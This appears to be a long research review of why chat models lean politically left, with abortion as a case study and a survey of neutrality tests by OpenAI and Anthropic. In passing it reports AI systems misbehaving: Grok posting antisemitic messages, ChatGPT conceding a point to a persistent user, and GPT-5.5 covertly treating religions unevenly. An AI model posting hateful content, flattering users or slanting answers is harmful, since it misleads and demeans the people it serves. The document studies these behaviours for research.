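Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models also inherit values that are not party political from their base models. They asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, while the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those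 built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The base models' own probabilities for these words differed in the same way.

To check that preference data was not responsible, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. In one run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed open. Removing most of the difference took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from the other two at that point. InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts each produced at least six pairs of answers, so the total was well above 100,000, though pairs from the same prompt overlap a good deal.

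If political associations persist in the same way, a liberal answer could receive a higher reward even though no rater preferred it. This is still an analogy, because freedom and love do not correspond to right and left. Repeating the experiment with political statements would test whether the analogy holds.

### Political text in the training data

Pretraining can give a model a liberal lean only if the pretraining text leans liberal. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the training data of three open models and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

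| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

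Political documents were a small minority of every dataset, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in all of them, by the widest margin in the example answers. The classifiers tended to mislabel left-leaning documents as neutral, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher.

The researchers also asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting guides, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They used 72 versions of each statement and collected 30 answers to each version. They then grouped the statements into eight policy areas. In each area, Olmo 3 took the same side at every stage of training, and only the strength of its stance differed. For example, the base model already opposed restrictive migration policy and supported environmental protection, although its signal was weak and not statistically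 significant in two areas.

For each policy area, Ceron and colleagues then calculated the balance of opinion in the training documents as (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. For Olmo, this balance correlated closely with the model's own stances, at 0.92 for the base model and Dolma 3, 0.96 for the supervised fine-tuned model and its fine-tuning data, and 0.93 for the DPO model and its DPO data. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not significant.

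These correlations cannot show which dataset is responsible, because the datasets resemble one another. The balance of opinion in one pretraining dataset correlates at 0.96 on average with the balance in another. Suppose that figure holds for Dolma 3 and the Pile. The stances of Olmo's base model must then also correlate with the Pile, on which it did not train, at a minimum of

0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77

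Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result is an association and does not show that changing the data would change the model. Still, if the lean begins with raters, it is hard to explain why a base model already leans left.

The ratio for the DPO data is easy to misread because DPO learns from the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one. A surplus of left-leaning text has no effect if both answers in a pair lean the same way. The issue of law and order offers a rough check. The stance on it in the DPO data differed noticeably from that in most of the other datasets, including the example answers, yet Olmo's stance stayed weak after DPO. The political content of the comparisons seems to have had little effect on this issue.

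### Whether base models already lean

Other tests of base models are less clear, mainly because base models are bad at answering questions. In the same 2024 study that found chat models left of centre, Rozado gave political orientation tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored close to the centre, much as random answers would. However, 42 percent of their replies were invalid, against 11 percent for chat models. In a sample of 110 replies, Rozado's own reading matched the automatic scoring only 56 percent of the time. He calls the result inconclusive.

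Random answers can hide a real lean. If a share q of a model's answers is random, and random answers average out at the centre, then

measured lean = (1 − q) × real lean

A base model with a real lean of −4 would score −1 if three quarters of its answers were random. Tuning that only taught it to answer coherently would move its score to −4, which would make it look as if the tuning had created the other three points of lean.

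Analysing free text avoids part of this problem. In the 2025 study, Rozado checked whether models used phrases typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress, whether their policy recommendations leaned left, and how positively they wrote about 290 public figures. Base models leaned mildly left on all three measures, and chat models leaned further left. On orientation tests, the base models again scored near the centre. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers to the tests may explain the discrepancy, and that incoherence may also have weakened the lean measured in free text.

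In an older study, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave versions of GPT-3 a 30-item questionnaire about moral values and compared the answers with those of American, South Korean and anonymous online participants. Most versions answered most like conservatives. DaVinci3, which the researchers believed OpenAI had tuned with reinforcement learning, answered most like a moderate South Korean. They suggest that the training data leaned slightly conservative and that tuning may have corrected this. This result matches Santurkar and colleagues' on the direction of the change, but it puts the tuned model in the centre rather than on the left.

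Neuman and colleagues asked seven chat models about the effect of their own fine-tuning. On 12 scales, the models were on average 13 percent more liberal than their estimate of a typical American, and estimated that this gap would fall to 3 percent without fine-tuning. These estimates are very weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model has no record of how each stage of training changed it. What it writes about the subject may only repeat common opinion about RLHF.

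They also compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found the tuned version 11 percent more liberal on average, which they took as confirmation of the self-reports. But Meta AI, the chatbot from the same company, had estimated that fine-tuning made it slightly less liberal. Most of the 11 percent also comes from a single scale, a set of statements about women, such as one accusing them of seeking power over men. The base model strongly agreed every time and the tuned model disagreed every time, which counts as a shift of 95 percent. The other 11 scales average only about 3 percent. The base model's answers about women may not reflect sexism, because a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would give the same ones.

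### How little text it takes to move a model

Relatively few example answers can change a model's politics. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 31,848 passages from conservative magazines, conservative authors and AI-written right-leaning answers. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, moved right on political orientation tests. A similar amount of left-leaning text produced LeftWingGPT, which moved left. RightWingGPT's fine-tuning data came to 6.8 million tokens, while Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on more than two million times as many.

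This shows that supervised fine-tuning can override whatever lean a model had before, but not that it caused the lean in commercial models, whose developers have no obvious reason to train them on opinion magazines. Rozado suggests that fine-tuning may have contributed indirectly, if other companies fine-tuned their models on ChatGPT's answers and the models picked up its politics. He doubts this could explain the results for all 24 chat models in his study.

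Fine-tuning can shift a model's politics even when the examples don't look political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were sober and factually defensible but emphasised free markets and low spending. The model's answers then shifted to the right on criminal justice, the environment and everyday matters such as holidays and food. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions shifted the model to the left. Training on a hundred conversations about music had a similar effect, shifting the model to the right when they featured country fans and to the left when they featured indie and hip-hop listeners. The model's answers barely changed on questions with no political association, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

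Graham and colleagues argue that the model infers a political identity from the examples and applies it elsewhere. They also put five of the training examples in the original GPT-4.1's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Its answers moved in the same direction but less far, which suggests that the model already associated, say, tax cuts with tough sentencing, and that fine-tuning only had to select which side it took.

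Ordinary assistant training might work in the same way. Developers want courteous, inclusive answers that avoid harm. If liberals write more of the text in that style, a model that learns the style could also pick up liberal opinions. Rozado similarly suggested in 2024 that cultural norms in the training data might spread to politics by association. Graham and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and one of their results fits it poorly. Rewriting the economics answers in the usual ChatGPT tone weakened the political shift in both directions, whereas a liberal style should have strengthened the liberal shift and weakened the opposite one.

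### What preference training adds

In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning had the most influence on a model's stances, and preference training then made smaller changes. The table shows how the probability of supporting and opposing answers changed after preference training on the same dataset, UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: oppose | DPO: support | DPO: oppose |
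|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.10 |

The model became more supportive with PPO but more opposed with DPO, even though both methods used the same comparisons. Opinions in the comparisons therefore cannot explain the difference. The reward model may be part of the reason, since PPO uses a separate one and DPO does not, but the methods also differ in other ways.

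When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs of answers with clearly opposite stances, DPO strengthened a stance the model already had more easily than it reversed one. Preference training can therefore build on a lean that arises during supervised fine-tuning.

Preference training can also create a tendency that was not there before. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training of two Olmo models. In the Instruct model, the preference was absent after supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply at the DPO stage. In the Think model, which went through the same stages, it never appeared. The Instruct model's comparisons ranked chat answers, whereas the Think model's ranked the quality of reasoning. DPO evidently had this effect only when the comparisons were about how an assistant should behave. By the same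 logic, DPO could create a political lean if the comparisons contained one.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) surveyed a broader set of biases, most of them unrelated to party politics, and found that bias increased at every stage of training. The total share of bias rose from 17.8 percent in the base model to 35.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2 percent after DPO and 51.5 percent after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The largest increase came from supervised fine-tuning, and the last stage did not use preference data.

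National biases also seem to appear late in training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven pairs of base and chat models which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in invented disputes, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral on China as a base model. After post-training, the odds of it siding with China were about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, attitudes to China moved in the direction expected from the developer's home country.

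The study's design does not fully support its title, because it compared base models only with finished ones. The change could have come from training on example answers as easily as from training on human ratings. Bladon and Bent also concede that base models may have preferences that a forced choice does not reveal.

### From a change after tuning to a cause

The usual argument is that human feedback causes the liberal lean, because tuned models lean further left than their base models and tuning relies on human feedback.

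Tuned models probably lean further left than base models. Opinion surveys, moral questionnaires and free text all suggest this. The size of the change is uncertain, because base models answer questions so badly that tuning would reveal a lean they already had, even if it added nothing to it.

The evidence that the lean comes from human feedback is weaker than the evidence that it comes from tuning in general. Comparing a base model with a finished one also captures the effects of supervised fine-tuning. That stage used the most lopsided data that Ceron and colleagues found, and it had the largest effect on stances in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues. Raters may still have influenced the lean indirectly, through example answers written by models that had already been through preference training.

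Even if a lean appeared only during preference training, that would not prove that the raters were liberal. Reward models can keep values from their base models, reward models trained only on facts also leaned left, and PPO and DPO produced opposite leans from the same comparisons. To attribute the lean to the raters, researchers would have to change the raters and find that the lean changed too.

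The case for pretraining faces the same objection, because it also rests on correlation. But the timing supports it, since the direction of the lean was present in Olmo 3 before the model was trained on any example answers or comparisons for chat. These results best fit an account in which pretraining gives models a weak leftward direction, example answers strengthen it, and preference training sometimes sharpens it further, as it may have done in text-davinci-003. However, Olmo is the only model family for which Ceron and colleagues had data from every stage, and its late pretraining already included some instruction data. A stronger test would pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on text with equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning opinion, and then give both the same post-training.

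## Abortion as a test case

In *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, Walker and Timoneda (2025) argue that OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make GPT-4 "less likely to take sides, make bold judgments" or use socially unacceptable language, and that this training also gave it a pro-choice bias. Whether both claims can be true depends on what they counted as a pro-choice answer.

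### Four senses of a pro-choice lean

A model could lean pro-choice by supporting legal access to abortion, judging abortion morally permissible, using the vocabulary of people who support access, or giving their arguments more room. One answer can score differently on each. For example, a model might write, "Abortion should be legal in early pregnancy, because bans push women into unsafe clinics. But it ends the life of an unborn child who has done no wrong and depends wholly on its mother, so it is usually immoral."

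| Sense | What the answer does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal access | Supports it in early pregnancy | Pro-choice |
| Morality | Calls abortion usually immoral | Pro-life |
| Vocabulary | Uses "unborn child" | Pro-life |
| Room for arguments | Spends 25 of its 39 words on the case against abortion | Pro-life |

A test that asked only about the law would record a pro-choice lean here. People hold mixed views too. Hartig, Cerda and Kallo (2026), in *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal*, report a Pew Research Center survey in which a third of Americans said two statements both described their views at least somewhat well: that only the pregnant woman herself should decide whether to end the pregnancy, and that an embryo is a person with rights.

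Vocabulary is hard to score because some things have no name that both sides accept. "Fetus" is the medical term, but to many opponents of abortion it sounds like a way of avoiding the word "child", while "unborn child" assumes that the fetus is a child, which many supporters dispute. The labelling instructions in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) class "abortion rights" as left-wing wording and plain "abortion" as neutral, which provides a neutral term for the issue but not for the fetus.

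An answer can also take no side and still lean in the last two senses. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Claude said that it aimed to stay neutral on abortion, then listed ethics, bodily autonomy, human rights and religious beliefs as the questions involved. The study labelled this reply neutral, which is correct in that the reply takes no position on whether abortion is moral or should be legal. But bodily autonomy is the central principle of one side, while the other side's central claim, that the fetus has a right to life, is at best implied by "human rights" or "religious beliefs". One short list is too little evidence to establish a lean, though counting what such lists include across thousands of answers might be enough.

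### Complaints from opponents of abortion

In February 2023, Public Discourse published an early complaint about how ChatGPT handled abortion. The writer got ChatGPT to agree that life begins at fertilisation and that killing an innocent human being is wrong, then asked whether it followed that elective abortion was wrong. ChatGPT avoided the question. It later conceded that avoiding it contradicted its earlier answers, and agreed that someone who knew only those two things would think abortion wrong.

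The writer suspected that OpenAI had configured ChatGPT, probably indirectly, never to call elective abortion wrong. In the exchange, ChatGPT withheld a moral verdict but did not endorse abortion. The argument works only if "human being" means the same thing in both premises. Many defenders of abortion accept that an embryo is a living human organism but deny that it has the moral status that makes killing a person wrong. ChatGPT could have pointed this out, and its admission of a contradiction may simply have been a concession to a persistent user.

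MercatorNet's *ChatGPT's surprising admission on abortion* describes a similar exchange from January 2025. George Matwijec, a philosophy teacher, got ChatGPT to describe abortion as the termination of a living human organism. ChatGPT added that the word "baby" was more contentious at that stage, and it left the moral question open. Matwijec says it also cited legal and social frameworks that often put the mother's autonomy and privacy first, which could count as giving more space to one side's argument. In the comments, Nathan Nobis, who argues against abortion bans, said that ChatGPT had rejected several common anti-abortion arguments when he asked about them.

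Matwijec and Nobis each got some answers that supported their own side, as one would expect if the answers depended heavily on the questions. Neither exchange measures ChatGPT's political lean, because people publish conversations they find striking, and a fair test would also have pressed ChatGPT from the other direction, for example by asking whether a woman's right over her own body proves that abortion is permissible.

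### Majority opinion, the midpoint and silence

Measuring a chat model's lean on abortion requires a baseline, and American surveys from 2026 provide several. The Pew figures below come from Hartig and colleagues' January survey of 8,512 adults. The Gallup figures come from a May poll that Hogenboom-Jones (2026) reported in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*. *Dobbs* is the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the national right to abortion.

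| Question | More permissive answer | More restrictive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: legal or illegal in all or most cases? | 60% legal | 38% illegal |
| Gallup: legal in all or most circumstances, or in few or none? | 48% all or most | 49% few or none |
| Gallup: morally acceptable or wrong? | 49% acceptable | 41% wrong |
| Gallup: pro-choice or pro-life? | 53% pro-choice | 42% pro-life |

The first two questions cover the same subject, but a clear majority favors broad legality in one and respondents split evenly in the other. A model telling users that most Americans want abortion to be legal in most cases would be right by Pew's figures but wrong by Gallup's. The baseline has also changed over time. Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion on Abortion* (2026) puts support for legality at only 47 percent in 2009, against 44 percent for illegality.

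Even with one survey, a developer could aim at three different targets. In Pew's detailed results, 11 percent want abortion illegal in all cases, 28 percent illegal in most, 37 percent legal in most and 23 percent legal in all. If these answers are scored 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10, the average American is at about 5.8 and the median American is at 6.7.

If a model followed majority opinion, its answer would be that abortion should be legal in most cases. An answer at the midpoint of the scale, 5, would have to be a compromise, perhaps legal abortion early in pregnancy and firm limits afterwards. That compromise is itself a position, and committed people on both sides reject it. A model that gave no opinion could not be placed on the scale.

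The choice of target can decide whether a model appears biased. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, included a Pew question on abortion in a survey test of 43 models and counted "legal in most cases" as a pro-Democratic answer. They asked each question repeatedly and calculated

score = (D − R) × (1 − H / log₂ 3)

D and R are the shares of pro-Democratic and pro-Republican answers, and H is the entropy of the answers, which rises as they become more mixed. On this question, a model that always gave the median American's answer would score 1, the most Democratic score possible. A model that answered at random in the same proportions as Pew's respondents would score about 0.09. The models' actual average was 0.23, but that figure combines abortion with immigration, the presidential election and views of the parties, so it is weak evidence about abortion alone.

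### One sentence in three languages

Walker and Timoneda had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" rather than answer survey questions. Each model completed it 500 times in each of three languages, English, Swedish and Polish. Human coders marked each completion as liberal (pro-choice) or not. The table shows the liberal share, calculated from their counts.

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
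|---|---|---|
| Polish | 21.8% | 32.2% |
| English | 25.8% | 89.6% |
| Swedish | 29.4% | 42.6% |

The study's best-known result is that GPT-3.5 was 23 percent more likely to produce a liberal completion in Swedish than in Polish. That figure compares probabilities from a statistical model, 0.534 for Swedish and 0.434 for Polish, which are well above the raw shares. In the raw counts, the liberal share was 35 percent higher in Swedish, a difference of 7.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 5 points.

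The direction of the difference between the two languages matches public opinion. Notes from Poland (2025) cites a Pew survey of ten European countries in which Poland had the highest share of people who thought abortion should be illegal, at 36 percent, and Sweden had the lowest, at 4 percent. GPT-3.5 more often completed the sentence with words such as "murderer" or "monster" in Polish, and more often described the woman as allowed to choose in Swedish.

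This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it compares languages within a single model. It supports the idea that models absorb opinions from their pretraining text. But the prompts were not exact translations. The Polish one is in the past tense and the Swedish one ends with an extra pronoun, so wording could account for some of the gap. Tuning may also have affected the model differently in each language.

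Only the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 bears on human feedback, and it is much weaker evidence. Walker and Timoneda write that the difference "can only be attributed to OpenAI's filtering methods", by which they mean both reinforcement learning and filters on the output. But the two models differ in more than filtering. By the article's own account, GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021 and GPT-4's in April 2023, so only GPT-4 could have learned from the public argument over *Dobbs*. GPT-3.5 is also a poor stand-in for an untuned model, because OpenAI had already tuned most of the models that go by that name, including text-davinci-003.

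The coding helps to explain how GPT-4 could become both less judgemental and more pro-choice. Completions that described the woman as in charge of her own body counted as liberal, while neutral and hostile completions both counted as "not liberal". Walker and Timoneda report that GPT-4 avoided judging whether abortion was right and treated it as a matter of individual choice. If a model avoids condemning a woman by describing the decision as hers, this method counts its restraint as a pro-choice lean.

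That is a reasonable way to code the text, because who should decide is a large part of the dispute over abortion, and a model can take a side on that question without giving its own view of abortion. The researchers similarly interpreted GPT-4's answers about Catalan independence as showing a pro-independence bias, because it mostly wrote that the Catalan people should decide, although 84 of its 500 completions in Spanish left the decision to the Spanish government.

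### How current assistants answer

Timoneda asked six newer systems directly whether abortion should be legal, which tests only the first sense of a pro-choice lean. Higher scores, up to 10, mean support for wider legal access. The simulated users were divided into five groups, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The last column gives the lowest and highest group averages, counting only replies that took a position.

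| System | No position, user's views unknown | No position, all users | Range of average positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | Moderate throughout |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 100% | None |

Five of the six systems almost never gave a position when a user asked the question without any introduction. GPT-5.5 nearly always did, and its first replies to such users averaged 6.79. This counts as a lean towards legality because Timoneda had set a neutral range of 4 to 6 in advance. It is also almost exactly the median American's position if Pew's four answers are evenly spaced.

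When Mistral took a position, it favoured legal abortion with every group of users, but that result comes from only 135 replies, which may not be typical.

Like DeepSeek and Mistral, other systems also showed a lean before the question came up, which a test of direct answers alone would miss. Gemma took no position in any of its 900 replies about legality, but its earlier replies to strongly liberal users leaned their way, reaching 7.03 on the same scale. Grok argued with those users and told them that abortion needed restrictions. In its last reply before the question, Claude leaned towards the side of strongly conservative users, but it always argued for exceptions too, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy.

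These are finished products, and Timoneda points out that an outsider usually cannot tell whether training, a hidden instruction or a filter produced a given behaviour.

### How human feedback could push either way

Raters' own views are the most obvious way in which human feedback could create a pro-choice lean, and the raters would not have to be unusually liberal. Suppose they compare one answer in favour of legal abortion with one against, and each picks the answer that matches their own view. The starting model gives both answers equally often, and β is 0.2, as in the earlier example with two political camps. Pew Research Center's figures then give these results:

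| Raters resemble | Legal / illegal in all or most cases | Tuned model gives the pro-legality answer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with a high school education or less | 54% / 44% | 74% |
| All American adults | 60% / 38% | 91% |
| American college graduates | 65% / 33% | 97% |

Replacing college-educated raters with a perfectly representative group of Americans would still leave the model with a strong lean, because tuning magnifies the majority view. The calculation does not measure the views of OpenAI's actual raters. Some InstructGPT raters were Filipino, and the Philippines bans abortion.

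A norm against demeaning women could have a similar effect even if no rater supported legal abortion. Someone who opposes abortion may still mark down a completion that calls a woman a monster. If training removes such completions, a larger share of the remaining ones will be neutral or pro-choice, and Walker and Timoneda's measure will rise. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but also with a change in pretraining text.

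Deference to medical bodies would have a less obvious effect. Raters who check answers for medical accuracy are likely to prefer clinical terms such as "fetus", which would affect only the model's vocabulary. If they also trust medical organisations that support legal access, they may reward answers that repeat those organisations' policy positions along with their clinical advice, which could affect the model's stance on the law.

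Rules against taking sides push the other way. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines for raters explicitly applied such a rule to abortion. Raters who followed it would have rewarded balanced answers whatever their own beliefs. Such a rule would affect verdicts about law and morality more directly than vocabulary or the order and length of arguments, unless the instructions covered those too.

Little of this has been tested directly. In Tam's comparison, tuning replaced Llama's pro-choice completion about abortion access with a balanced one. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift on politics in general, using posts by politicians from 23 countries. Between the base and tuned versions, the share of neutral responses rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent in Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent in Llama, and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent in Qwen. Both studies cover post-training as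 a whole.

Only Bhatia and colleagues measured models' stances on abortion just before and just after preference training. The stances stayed largely stable when people had compared the answers used for training. This is evidence that preference training does not automatically make a model pro-choice. However, the two answers in each pair usually took similar stances, so the raters' opinions about abortion had little chance to influence the model.

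None of these studies varied the raters' views on abortion, the rule about insults or the reliance on medical guidance while keeping everything else the same, so they don't isolate the effect of human feedback on a pro-choice lean. Researchers could easily answer part of the question with a public reward model. They could write one balanced answer, swap "fetus" for "unborn child" or reverse the order of the arguments, and see whether the score changes.

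## Training chat models to be even-handed

Several developers now name political neutrality as a goal, write down what it requires and test their models for it, instead of leaving it to their raters' preferences. A current model that takes no side on abortion may therefore be following written policy.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which it has revised several times since the first draft in 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced the February 2025 version, under which models should be objective by default and not steer users "with an agenda". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule in that version, so a user can override it, for example by asking for a one-sided speech for a higher minimum wage.

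A separate rule on fairness has more force because, in the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) places it at the root level, which nobody can override in a conversation. In OpenAI's example, identical proofs of the Pythagorean theorem by Mike and Maria must get the same mark. The rule allows discussion of group differences, and a model that refuses to report average test scores by ethnicity breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the latest revision, from August 2026, clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in political questions.

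OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, to make ChatGPT less objective on purpose. The promise covers only OpenAI's own products, so another company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model can still give it a political slant. OpenAI defends giving users and developers this much freedom by arguing that a company that trained models to obey only socially beneficial instructions would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

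The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the models do not always follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" and present tests of how closely models follow it.

Other developers have published shorter statements. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for balanced information on contested questions, neutral wording and restraint about volunteering opinions, but rejects false balance. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted a model that could explain both sides of a dispute. It attributed the lean to the text available on the internet and did not blame its raters. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It withdrew the instruction within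 days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X.

### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. OpenAI drew 100 topics from party platforms and cultural disputes, then wrote five questions on each, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. For example, the charged liberal question about the US border with Mexico includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one opens with the claim that the country is "being invaded".

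OpenAI also wrote model answers to show what the Spec requires. It then had GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, grade every answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user has not asked for that
- refusing a political question without good reason

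Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's own reference answers also scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, mostly as personal opinions, lopsided coverage or amplified language, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This difference could reflect a liberal lean in the models or a more provocative set of liberal questions, and the published results do not show which.

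OpenAI applied the same grading to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That estimate covers all answers, including recipes, homework and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. It could be up to 1 percent if one answer in a hundred is political, or up to 10 percent if one in a thousand is.

The test covers only American English and leaves out answers that rely on web search. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that OpenAI never defines bias and only lists behaviours it wants to stop. This is slightly unfair, since a list of five measurable faults partly defines bias. But most of the faults concern the model's manner, and a model could avoid most of them while still treating the two sides differently. The grader also reads one answer at a time, so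 it might pass both a warm essay for a higher minimum wage and a grudging one against it.

### Anthropic's paired requests

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that compares how chat models respond to requests from opposing political sides. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite positions, such as essays for and against a policy. A judge model rates whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and quality. The test also measures how often the model refuses and how often its answers mention the opposing view. In Anthropic's own results, the two Claude models scored 94 and 95 percent for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97, Grok 4 96, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66.

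Anthropic says it trains Claude to be even-handed by writing down character traits it wants Claude to have and using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. As in Constitutional AI, a written description replaces much of the raters' work.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, put newer models through Anthropic's test.

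| Model | Even-handed | Refusals | Mentions opposing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

Refusals explain less than half of Grok's low score. Even if each refusal fell in a different pair, they would affect only 20 percent of pairs, while Grok treated 47 percent unevenly.

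A model can score high for even-handedness and still lean politically. Phan and colleagues also ran a forced-choice test in which models picked between American policy proposals, then placed the results on an axis with politicians whose preferences another language model had simulated. Joe Biden came out at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. GPT-5.5 was at −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 at −5.0, although both scored 90 percent for even-handedness. Grok 4.3, the least even-handed model in the table, was closest to the middle at +3.0.

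### The US order on "woke" AI

Developers have a commercial reason to make their models even-handed. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (Briefly, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply. In December the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to ask sellers for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions.

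The argument for the order is that a government serves people of every party, so it may reasonably refuse to pay for a tool that favours one party. The order applies only to government purchases, and it allows a model to argue for a side when a user asks.

Critics answer that a government can define neutrality to suit itself. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma and offers no conservative example. A later administration could keep the wording and substitute a different example. The order covers only federal purchases, but it could still affect other customers, because a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government. This criticism does not refute the idea of asking for neutrality, but it suggests that a buyer should specify a test with matched requests from both sides, which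 is harder to manipulate than a list of forbidden ideas.

The researcher Thilo Hagendorff raises a more basic objection. He argues that well-aligned models inevitably lean left, and complains that researchers who treat the lean as a problem are "actively arguing against AI alignment". If he is right, training a model to be neutral should make it less helpful, honest or harmless. One experiment partly tests this prediction.

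### Rewarding equal treatment

Phan and colleagues wanted to remove what they call covert political bias, in which a model takes no open position but treats the two sides differently. They asked GPT-5.5 for harsh criticism of Christianity and of Islam. Either answer might look reasonable alone, but the model gave a long list of harms for Christianity, while for Islam it declined to make a "blanket attack", offered a shorter critique and carefully distinguished the religion from its followers.

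To measure this, they chose 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They used five wordings to ask models to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each subject was, which made 1,000 pairs of requests. One judge model compared the two answers in each pair for slanted framing, using a list of 38 techniques. These included selective evidence and "weaponized nuance", which means calling a matter complex only when the simple conclusion is unwelcome. A second judge rated how helpful each answer was.

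The researchers call the second measure "helpfulness consistency", but it averages the scores of single answers without comparing them. A model that helped one side fully and the other side half as much would get the same score as one that gave both sides three quarters of full help. Average helpfulness is still useful, because a model can easily look balanced by saying very little. Claude 3 Opus, an old model, scored 48.6 percent for balanced framing, higher than any current model except the researchers' own, but only 24.4 percent for helpfulness.

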